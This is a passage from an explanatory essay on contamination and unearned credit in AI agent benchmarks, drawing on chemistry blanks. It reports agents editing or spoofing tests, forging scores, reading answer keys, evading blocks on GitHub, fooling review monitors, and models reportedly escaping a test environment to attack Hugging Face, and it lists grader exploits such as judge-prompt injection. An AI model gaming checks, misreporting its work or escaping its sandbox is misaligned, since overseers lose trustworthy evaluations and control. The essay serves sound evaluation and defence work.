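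The model passed about 637 of the 731 tasks (87.1%), and about 401 of those passes (63%) involved a retrieved fix. Under the stricter harness, it passed about 103 fewer tasks. If all the lost passes came from retrieved fixes, the model could still solve about 298 of those 401 bugs (74%) without looking them up. This is close to the 8 out of 11 (73%) on BrowseComp, although the agreement may be a coincidence. The estimate also depends on the auditor's judgments and on comparing two separate sets of runs.

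Lookups still matter for comparisons because they help some models much more than others. Composer 2.5 fell by 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Composer 2.5 ranks ninth in the ordinary harness and last in the strict one. Effort also matters. The gap for Opus 4.8 was 3.8 to 5.2 points at the three lower effort settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. A single correction for all models would therefore be wrong for most of them.

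### A task with no honest solution

An evaluator could make a field blank from a task that has no honest solution. The agent would get the usual machine, tools, network access, instructions and time limit. If it passed, it must have used a route the evaluator hadn't intended.

A program that searches the disk for answers is cheaper to run than a capable agent, but it can miss answers that the agent could find by trying places and methods the program's author didn't list.

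The way the evaluator makes the task impossible determines which routes the blank can detect. Here are three designs, of which the first two are proposals for hacking challenges:

| Design | What a pass could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the flag with a new random string and remove the target system | A copy of the new flag within the agent's reach | Published walkthroughs, which give the old flag |
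| Keep the old flag and remove the target system | The flag in a file, on the web or in the model's memory | Unintended ways into the target system |
| Make a coding task's tests contradict its description | Edited tests, or code written only to satisfy them | The real fix in the Git history, because it now fails |

The first design would have caught the flag in CAISI's configuration file if the harness had copied the new flag there as it had the old one. The second would have caught GPT-5's walkthrough. A single impossible task can't detect every source of contamination, just as a reagent blank can't detect contamination from the boat.

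Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tried the third design in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and made two impossible versions of each. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result in one test, for example by requiring f(2) to equal 5 when the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it, so f(2) had to equal both 4 and 5.

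A language model wrote the changes to the tests, and some of the changed tests could still be passed. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the original fix and an empty fix against the new tests, and removed any task where either fix passed. Unlike in an ordinary benchmark, the original fix has to fail in this blank. The check excluded 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They also dropped tasks whose original fix failed the original tests in their setup, which left 349 tasks in each version.

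The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test, counted how many times the test had called it, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

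These rates depended heavily on the setup. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones, although the instructions did not significantly affect scores on the ordinary problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

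A field blank has to use the same instructions as the scored runs. If an evaluator ran the impossible tasks (the blank) with strict instructions and the real tasks with loose ones, the blank could show almost no gaming even though the agent gamed the tests in most of the scored runs where it got stuck.

### Why 54% isn't a correction

GPT-5's 54% pass rate on impossible tasks isn't a suitable field blank for the ordinary SWE-bench, so it shouldn't be subtracted from the model's score there. A field blank has to be exposed to the same conditions as the samples, but Zhong and colleagues let the agents read and edit the tests, which the original benchmark hides, and resubmit after failures. When they hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code written to cope with unexpected tests, which isn't clearly cheating.

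Even a blank from the right environment can be hard to use as a correction. Let p be the share of ordinary tasks that an agent can solve honestly, and c the share of the remaining tasks that it passes by cheating. Then

score = p + (1 − p)c

With a score of 86% and c at 54%, p is about 70%. This assumes that the agent cheats as often on tasks that are too hard for it as on impossible ones, which may well be false. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. The tasks an agent can't solve honestly are mostly hard, so the true c may be lower. If c were 20%, p would be about 83%.

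The formula also can't identify which passes were dishonest. An impossible task can show that an agent can and will cheat in a given environment, and the record of the run can show how. To find out which scores on ordinary tasks are affected, the evaluator has to read the records of those runs or repeat the tasks with that method of cheating blocked.

Reading records of the runs to find cheating isn't fully reliable either. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to identify cheating in runs that had passed impossible SWE-bench tasks, it caught only 57% to 65% of it. In one case, an agent wrote code that contradicted the task and justified it by citing compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted the justification.

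### Repeating solvable tasks offline

An offline rerun measures the effect of network access on ordinary scores by comparing results on the same solvable tasks with and without the network. Unlike an impossible task, this doesn't depend on whether the agent behaves the same way when no honest answer exists. But it only tests the route that the evaluator closed. An answer in a local file would help the agent in both runs, so its effect would cancel out, as fixed contamination does in a spike recovery.

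The comparison needs many tasks because agents vary from run to run. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, it will pass online and fail offline in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of pairs of runs by chance alone, so one such pair proves very little. Over 731 tasks, the difference between scores near 87% and 73% has a standard error of about 2 points if the runs are independent, so the 14-point fall in Jain's test is far too large to be chance.

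Programmers read online documentation and look up error messages, which an agent without a network can't do. Some of the 103 lost passes may therefore be tasks that Opus 4.8 would have solved through legitimate research rather than by finding the answers. Jain acknowledges that access to the web or to a project's history may be part of what an evaluation is meant to test.

A third run, in which the evaluator blocks only pages that contain answers, can help separate the effect of leaked answers from that of other research. If an agent scored 80% with open access, 72% with those pages blocked, and 65% offline, leaked answers would account for 8 points and other research for 7. BrowseComp needs this third run because it tests web browsing, which an agent can't do offline.

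Blocking only the answers is difficult, however. One agent in Jain's study found a copy of SWE-bench on another site, with the hidden tests and the correct fix. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. An evaluator can't assume a run was offline just because the settings required it, and has to check what the agent reached.

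Models can also find answers in software packages. In CAISI's records, o3 sometimes installed the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the corrected source code. A harness that allows access to package sites, as Cursor's does, also has to restrict which versions the model can install. Epoch AI avoids the problem by installing the required packages in advance.

Resetting the machine between runs removes another source of answers, the files left by earlier runs. An evaluator can measure the effect of resetting by running the same tasks in the same order twice, once on a machine that keeps its files and once on a fresh machine for every task. If only the first series improves as it goes on, information is carrying over between tasks. Running a do-nothing agent straight after a successful run takes less compute, but it can't detect leftover files that help only when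 an agent opens or reads them.

### Telling a remembered answer from a found one

Blocking network access doesn't remove training-data contamination, so a model may still produce a published answer from memory. Running the hacking challenge with the old flag and no target system can help distinguish memory from web lookup. If the model passes online but not offline, it probably found the flag on the web. If it also passes offline, with no copy of the flag on the machine, it probably remembered the flag.

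Coding tasks need a different test, because an agent can often work out a fix from the code. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* gave models only the bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, without the repositories, and asked which file contained the bug. The best model was right 76% of the time. That suggests the models remembered the fixes, but a bug report may mention the faulty part of the program, and a model may know a popular project's layout without having seen the fix. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) adds a needed comparison with other benchmarks. With no extra information about the projects, models were six times better at finding the edited files on SWE-bench Verified than on the other benchmarks.

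Another common test gives a model the first part of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, November 2026) measured how often this test is wrong, using seven models and 500 mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. As a blank, Anand added 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 30 problems from 2026 appeared after all seven models, so the models can't have memorised them.

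The test gave false positives when it left the models too little text to complete. Given the first 80% of an AIME problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% of cases for the 2026 problems alone. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. When the models saw only 40% or 60% of each problem, they never reproduced the rest exactly.

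A looser rule that also counts close matches gave false alarms even at 60%. Its results on MATH-500 also depended on how much text was missing. It flagged Qwen2.5-7B on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words missing, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing.

Anand reduced the false alarms by checking whether models from other families could complete the same problem. If they could, the ending was probably predictable. This lowered the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and to less than 2% for models outside its family. The other models serve as a kind of blank for each problem, although the check would miss real memorisation if all the models had seen the same text.

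The test can also miss contamination. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each problem. DeepSeek trained that model further to produce R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which completed only 2.6% exactly. The newer model may have lost the memorised text, or it may have kept some of the benefit without being able to recite the questions. Anand treats the 2.6% result as a possible false negative because no one has measured how much of the original model's advantage survived the further training.

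## The Berkeley audit: high scores with no task solved

An impossible task reveals only the shortcuts that a particular model tries. To find others, an auditor can read the harness's code and write a program that collects as many points as possible without doing the tasks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, did this to eight prominent agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that the program scored at or near 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a desktop computer.

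A fuller account, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. It describes an auditing program called BenchJack and reports its results on ten benchmarks, again including OSWorld.

### How BenchJack works

BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code, to first map the evaluation: how the harness starts, how the grader scores, and where output from the agent under test reaches the grader. Claude Code then checks the code for eight classes of flaw and lists the tasks that each flaw affects. Finally, it writes an attack, runs it, and revises it to pass more tasks.

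The attack must start the benchmark in the official way and leave its files alone until the evaluation begins. If the benchmark has its own working scaffold, the attack uses it but replaces the model with a script that returns prepared replies. The script may use only information and actions that a real model would have during the test.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, and ran BenchJack again on the repaired version. These are the tasks it passed:

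| Benchmark | Type of task | Passed at first | Passed after one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software bugs | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
| FrontierSWE | Very long programming projects | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Typing commands into a terminal | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
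| WebArena | Using websites | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| NetArena | Managing computer networks | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| SkillsBench | Applying coding skills | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |

(The paper's overview gives Terminal-Bench 89 tasks, but its detailed results cover 241.)

### How the auditors knew that no task was solved

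The main evidence that no task was solved is the design of the attacks. On SWE-bench Verified, the script submitted the same change for all 500 bugs. That change interfered with the software that reports test results and didn't address any bug. The attacks on Terminal-Bench and on NetArena's largest section also each used one prepared reply for every task. A reply that ignores the task can't have solved it, so nobody needs to read hundreds of records to rule out honest work on these benchmarks.

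BenchJack also includes a validation step, in which the coding agent rereads the attack, checks it against the rules and corrects it. This is weaker evidence because the same system wrote the attack.

Two of the results rely on steps that a model under test might not be able or allowed to take. On WebArena, a language model grades some of the answers. The script that stood in for the agent's model also answered the grader's calls and marked its own answers correct, but a real agent doesn't control the grader's model. The script had already read the answer key, so an independent judge would probably have accepted many of the same answers, but 812 out of 812 is still likely to be too high. On MLE-bench, the attack downloaded the original competition data and used it to reconstruct the hidden answers, although BenchJack's instructions prohibit agents from downloading files to cheat. The script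 did not do the intended work in either case.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues counted 219 separate flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and the second kind produced the near-perfect scores. They also turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 items for benchmark developers. One item is to run an agent that returns empty responses on every task, and it belongs to only one of the eight classes, gaps in the scoring logic. The controls for the other classes in this table are proposals:

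| Class of flaw | A harmless control that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share files or processes | An agent that leaves a marker file, to see whether the grader's side can read it |
| The agent can reach the answers | A program that searches for them |
| The grader runs the agent's output as code | A reply that would only print a marker if the grader ran it |
| The agent's text can instruct a judge model | A wrong answer that asks for full marks |
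| The grader matches text too loosely | One long reply, full of common words and numbers, for every task |
| The scoring logic has gaps | A do-nothing agent |
| The grader trusts results that the agent could have written | An agent that leaves a false result where the grader looks |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | A list of what the agent can read, change and contact |

Some serious flaws show up without an attacker. BenchJack's instructions cite FieldWorkArena, whose grader checked that the last message came from the agent but not what it contained. Any reply would pass, so one run with a fixed, meaningless reply would have exposed the flaw.

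SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is the opposite case. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on it without completing a single job. The tests were in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could write to. The password stopped the agent from reading the tests, but not from listing or replacing them. A do-nothing agent would leave the tests unchanged and presumably fail, and a reference solution would pass, so neither control would reveal that an agent could forge the whole score.

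### Why one figure is a floor and the other an estimate of exposure

A do-nothing agent's score is a lower bound on the unearned credit available in a benchmark, since any agent can get at least that much with no skill and no intent to cheat. (A real agent can still score lower by taking a wrong action, as on τ-bench.) BenchJack's score measures how many tasks an active program passed without doing the work. It estimates how exposed the benchmark is to cheating, and it depends on the program as well as the benchmark.

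The chemical comparison is weakest here because an agent may well search its machine for answers, whereas the water in a procedural blank only picks up lead from whatever it touches.

BenchJack's closest counterpart in Patterson's laboratory was the hot acid that drew lead out of new bottles. The lead in the acid showed that a bottle needed more cleaning, but a chemist wouldn't subtract that amount from a lake sample's measurement, because cold lake water would probably pick up much less lead from the same bottle. Unlike hot acid, which will extract about as much lead next year as it does now, newer models may find shortcuts that today's models miss.

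BenchJack's results depend heavily on the attack. Its result on OSWorld rose from 73% in April to 100% in May, presumably because the attack had improved. On AgentBench, all 300 of its original passes were database tasks. After the repairs, it passed 135 operating-system tasks through a weakness the repairs had left in place. At least 435 of the 903 tasks (48%) had therefore been exposed from the start, although the first audit put the figure at 33%.

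How often an attack succeeds also depends on what the attacker knows. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass tasks without solving them, but didn't show them the grader's code. The models succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) from five benchmarks, and on 13 of the 89 tasks (15%) in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which could read the grader's code and reuse one attack on every task, passed every Terminal-Bench task it tried.

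Real models can also solve tasks honestly, even when told to cheat, so Zhong and colleagues couldn't rely on the design of the attack to rule out honest solutions. They had a language model classify all 4,848 passing runs, and it labeled a quarter of them genuine solutions. They then checked by hand the first 49 tasks it had marked as hackable and found no errors.

Neither kind of control shows how much of an ordinary model's score is unearned. If a do-nothing agent scores 0% on a benchmark and BenchJack scores 100%, a model that scores 60% could have earned all of its points or none of them.

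### Repairs that held and repairs that didn't

The first round of repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack usually found new ones. Its score fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. Wang and colleagues found that repairs tended to hold when the grader read only material produced outside the agent's container or process. SWE-bench Pro's repaired harness kept more of the grading out of the agent's reach than SWE-bench Verified's did, and BenchJack passed 23% of tasks on Pro compared with 80% on Verified. An agent with full control of the machine that later runs the tests can usually find another component to replace.

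Leaks from public answers were just as hard to fix. MLE-bench draws its hidden test sets from public data, and BenchJack could still match the rows to the originals after the repairs. This failed in only one of the 75 competitions, because a perfect score there equaled the gold-medal threshold and the repaired rule required a higher score.

The FrontierSWE result needs more caution. The auditors couldn't obtain the proper software images for the repaired run, so the harness used minimal substitutes, and most tasks had an empty project folder. Several test scripts stopped at the missing files before the repair took effect. Wang and colleagues explain that BenchJack could also get around the repair where it did run, but the 17 out of 17 is partly an artifact of the audit. A reference solution would probably have failed in those empty folders and exposed the problem.

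Some of the remaining passes on OSWorld and WebArena hardly required an attack. OSWorld includes about 30 impossible tasks, which an agent passes by giving up. After the repairs, a program that waited a few steps and then gave up passed 29 of them. On WebArena, a program that always gave the same reply, full of numbers and common short answers, passed 52 tasks. A developer could easily run both programs as blanks before every release.

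After three rounds of repairs, BenchJack passed no tasks on OSWorld or WebArena and less than 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues call the first two "unhackable", but a chemist would report "not detected", because a stronger attacker might still find an exploit.

A grader that rejected every submission would also reduce BenchJack's score to zero. The repair process has an attacker and a defender, but no step to confirm that correct work still passes. One repair to SWE-bench Verified rejects any submission that changes certain configuration files, and a genuine bug fix might need to change one. Evaluators therefore need the equivalent of a spike recovery after each repair, to check that known correct solutions still pass.

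Zhong and colleagues included a known positive in their repair process. One model attacks the grader, a second repairs it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. If the honest attempt fails, the process discards the repair. To save time on KernelBench, they used the reference solution in place of the third model's attempt. The repairs then blocked a legitimate way of compiling code that the reference solution didn't use. Known positives therefore have to reflect the variety of real submissions.

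Their repairs reduced the success rate of a stronger attacking model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks.

### Whether models use the shortcuts

A possible exploit found in such an audit is not evidence that any model used it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show leading models using these attacks in normal runs, and they add that some of the attacks might be hard for a model to devise. A finding of 100% exposure is therefore no reason to dismiss every score on a leaderboard.

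It is still a reason to look at the records, though, and measured use varies widely. One low figure comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks that take agents hours. Its developers had tested it with both passive and active controls. Before release, they checked that a missing submission got the minimum score and that the untouched starting solution got its expected score. They also told agents to raise their scores without doing the work, and in some trials gave them the grader's code. The final grader runs offline, away from the agent's workspace.

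Language models then reviewed all 2,912 scored runs by 14 models, and people checked every case included in the count. They found attempts to cheat in 38 runs (1.3%), and only eight of those runs earned any credit. Setting those eight scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no ranks. Gemini 4 Argon accounted for about 11 of the 38 cases, with attempts to cheat in 5.3% of its runs.

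OWE-Bench also reduced the reward for copying. On one design task, agents could submit stored copies of public models, but these scored close to zero because Cole and colleagues had set the task's zero point at the score of such a copy.

Other tests have found far more cheating than the 0.3% of runs that CAISI found on Cybench. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Since the models passed 41.5% of their runs on average, those passes made up about 15% of all runs. Zhong and colleagues cite METR figures showing that the model o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, an earlier test of AI research skills. Buntz adds that the rate reached 100% on some RE-Bench tasks where the model could see the scoring code.

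These rates come from different models, tasks and definitions of cheating, so none can serve as a standard correction. The 1.3% from OWE-Bench, in particular, is weak evidence of how often the same models would cheat on a benchmark that lets them access its grader.

The reply also matters less when developers train models on the same tasks. A model that finds a shortcut by chance during training earns a reward for it and may learn to use it again, so a shortcut that no current model exploits can still affect the next one.

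To find how much of a particular score was unearned, an evaluator has to review the records or rerun the model on repaired tasks. Kouremetis's review lowered the average from 41.5% to 26.1% by counting every pass that involved cheating as a failure. Some models might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so the true figure probably lies between the two. A rerun with the shortcuts closed would narrow the range, provided honest solutions still pass.

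Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating overall but did not stop it. Under the strictest instructions Kouremetis tried, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating. In four models, an instruction against cheating increased it.

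## Scaffolds that change or leak into the score

The scaffold writes the agent's prompt, so a mistake in the scaffold can give the model test material, including answers, before it takes any action. The scaffold also determines what the model remembers and which tools it has, so a better one legitimately lets the same model solve more tasks. When a score rises after a scaffold change, the evaluator needs to know whether the cause was a better scaffold or leaked test material.

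### Test tasks among the worked examples

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) set out to run many models on the same benchmarks under comparable conditions. For τ-bench's airline tasks, they used a "few-shot" scaffold from the benchmark's official code repository. It puts worked examples in the prompt to show the model how to handle a customer. Some of the examples, which the scaffold loaded from a file, were tasks from the test itself.

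Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on the runs when they found the problem, which the scores hadn't revealed. They were reviewing the records with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to read each record and flag behaviour that matches a written description. One description covered passes that depended on leaked answers. The review led them to the file, and they withdrew every score from that scaffold. Their τ-bench comparisons now use only a general-purpose scaffold.

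They kept some of the records as examples of costly mistakes. One model refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100, and another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. Keeping these records seems reasonable, since a leaked example could easily explain an undeserved pass but is less likely to cause a wrong refund.

Because the file came with the benchmark, any other group that used this scaffold would have had the same leak. Their scores might have agreed closely, just as laboratories that buy contaminated acid from the same supplier might get similar results.

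### Replacing the examples

A do-nothing agent would not have revealed the leak in this scaffold. It never reads the prompt, so it would pass the same tasks whether the examples were leaked or clean. In the same way, a blank prepared without the contaminated acid would not reveal the contamination. A reference solution would also miss the leak, since it passes whatever the prompt contains.

A simple program that compared the text of every prompt with that of every test task could have found the leak before anyone paid for a run. To catch reworded copies, an evaluator could write an agent that looks for an example resembling the customer's request and repeats the actions in it. If this agent passes more tasks than the do-nothing agent, the prompt probably contains answers.

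Neither check measures how much a real model gained. For that, the evaluator could rerun the model with replacement examples of the same number, length and layout, written about customers who aren't in the test. Deleting the examples would be a worse comparison, because they also teach the model legitimate things, such as how to call the tools. Suppose the file contained 10 of the 50 test tasks, and a model passed these numbers of tasks:

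| Examples in the prompt | The 10 leaked tasks | The other 40 tasks | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 20 | 58% |
| Replacements | 5 | 20 | 50% |
| None | 4 | 16 | 40% |

In this invented case, the leak added 8 points to the score. An evaluator who only deleted the examples would have estimated 18, but 10 of those points came from the ordinary instruction the examples gave. The other 40 tasks help check the replacements, because if the model had also passed fewer of those, the new examples might have been worse than the old ones. A real test would need several runs per task, since a difference of four passes out of ten could easily be chance.

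### Quantities defined by their method

The 10 points from ordinary instruction aren't an error, but they depend on the instruction as well as the model. Biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, also depends on how it is measured, unlike the total amount of copper in a lake sample. The test measures the oxygen that microbes consume as they break down organic matter in the water, which varies with time and temperature. The standard version lasts five days, in the dark, at 20 °C. A laboratory that waited ten days would get a higher figure without making a mistake, because it would be measuring a different quantity.

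Chemists call such a quantity operationally defined, or method-defined. They still need blanks, because the water they use to dilute the sample can consume some oxygen. But no blank can remove the difference between a five-day and a ten-day result, so chemists have to state the method with the result and only compare results from the same method.

An agent's score is also partly defined by the method used to measure it. A model can't play a game or repair a program without some scaffold to pass information back and forth, so evaluators can only score the model and scaffold together and can't recover a score for the model alone.

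### One model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 puts agents into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and tests models in two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize calls both setups harnesses, but they differ in the scaffold, as the term is used here.

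In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% with a provider adapter.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail about the previous model, at six levels of reasoning effort. These are four of them, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

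| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. An evaluator who used only the standard setup would conclude that effort matters enormously, and that a little reasoning is worse than none. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

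The adapter gives the model back its own earlier reasoning. That reasoning contains nothing about a game that the model hadn't worked out itself, so the adapter doesn't leak the answers. It does change what the model can do, and both scores are valid if each is reported with the name of its setup.

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't say which setup produced it. It gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6, from July, and 99.95% for GPT-6, from September. The first is a standard score, since The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 7.8% as the model's result in the official setup. The second must come from the adapter, because GPT-6 Astra reached only 62.7% without it. A reader comparing the two rows would see a rise of 92 points in two months, but the rise in the standard setup was 55 points.

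The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on the 99.9% score when it announced that artificial general intelligence had arrived. ARC Prize had published both scores that day.

### The same models in different scaffolds

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers more models and tasks. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. Their harness keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark, so an evaluator can change one without changing the other. This was rarely possible with earlier published results. Only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of the paper's listed models and settings in the same scaffold.

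Direct comparisons of scaffolds covered three benchmarks. One comparison used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested models with both SWE-Agent, which is designed for repairing code, and a general-purpose scaffold that has the same tools for every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% with SWE-Agent and 42% with the general-purpose scaffold. The same switch lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12% and o3's from 46% to zero.

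A score of zero from a model that can solve nearly half the tasks looks more like an instrument failure than a low reading. Someone would have to read the records to tell whether o3 used the tools poorly or the scaffold failed to work with it. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting that many scaffolds relied on, and those scaffolds stopped working until their developers changed them. Scaffolds can also fail silently when a provider limits requests, and the harness then records the failure as a wrong answer.

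Kapoor and colleagues found another artifact in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark instructed agents to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold instructed them to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold and explained why they were giving up, which the grader counted as a wrong answer. A scripted agent that gives up as the scaffold specifies would have revealed the conflict.

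The interface used to reach the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI reports that the developer MiniMax found a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a commonly used one. When Epoch AI tested an OpenAI model through one provider, the model performed equally well at low, medium and high reasoning effort because the setting never reached it. Evaluators could routinely check for this fault by changing a setting that is known to affect the score, which works a little like a spike. If the score doesn't change, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.

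### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

The computer that an agent works on also affects its score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, Anthropic describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource settings with the same model, harness and tasks. At the strictest setting, the system shut down a task's container (its isolated workspace) as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, while the loosest setting had no limit.

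The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. On a leaderboard, several models can score within 6 points of each other.

Fewer infrastructure failures seem to explain only part of the rise. These failures fell from 5.8% of runs at the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times, the score barely changed, so most of the runs that crashed would probably have failed anyway. Above that, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every run saved from crashing had passed, more than 2 points of the rise would remain unexplained. The agents were evidently solving some tasks in ways that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages.

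The crashes are an artifact of the evaluation, and evaluators should prevent them. The extra solutions are more like the oxygen that microbes consume between the fifth day and the tenth. A benchmark should exclude them if it tests whether agents can work within tight limits, and count them if it tests what agents can do with a normal computer. Either way, evaluators should report the limit with the score. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both a guaranteed amount and a maximum, chosen so that agents score about the same at both.

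The size of the effect depends on the tasks. In a similar experiment on SWE-bench, Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory, and the score rose by only about 1.5 points.

A do-nothing agent uses almost no memory, so it would score the same at every memory limit. A reference solution might also fit within the strictest limit, because its author already knew an efficient method. To find out how the limit affects scores, an evaluator has to run a real model at more than one limit.

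### One scaffold for all, or one for each

Evaluators disagree about what to do when the choice of scaffold matters this much. ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes scores easier to compare and prevents anyone from raising a score by designing a scaffold around the test. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only this interface.

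OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues for adapting the scaffold. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and removed the oldest parts of long conversations. OpenAI trains its models to use that reasoning and keeps it in its own products, so the standard setup tests the model under conditions that OpenAI's customers rarely see.

OpenAI has a point, because identical treatment can still favour some models. A scaffold that discards hidden reasoning does more harm to a model that relies on it than to one that writes everything in its notes. The Decoder reports that the two sides disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it had, ARC Prize didn't treat the models alike in its standard setup.

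But there is no obvious point to stop adapting. A developer could add a few hints about common types of puzzle, then rules for particular games, until the score mostly measured what the developer knew about the test. The scaffold would then be leaking test content, much as τ-bench's examples did. Even without hints, a developer who tries fifty scaffolds and reports the best result will benefit from some luck. Epoch AI warns that customising the setup for each model risks this kind of tuning to the test.

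One possible rule is to allow only features that the developer offers to all its customers and fixed before seeing the tasks. The Provider Adapter seems close to meeting this rule, since keeping reasoning and condensing conversations are useful for many kinds of work. Another option is to give each developer the same budget to adapt its scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks, and then run the real test once.

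The better choice depends on the evaluation's purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack should adapt the scaffold, because an attacker would, and a low score from a poor scaffold would be falsely reassuring. Someone tracking progress from year to year needs a fixed setup. Epoch AI similarly recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for finding the limits of what they can do. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score on its leaderboard.

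### Crossing models with scaffolds

A model that scores differently in two scaffolds shows that the scaffold matters, but the effect may not be the same for every model. To find out, an evaluator has to run each model in each scaffold. If a better scaffold raised every score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same and either scaffold would do for comparisons.

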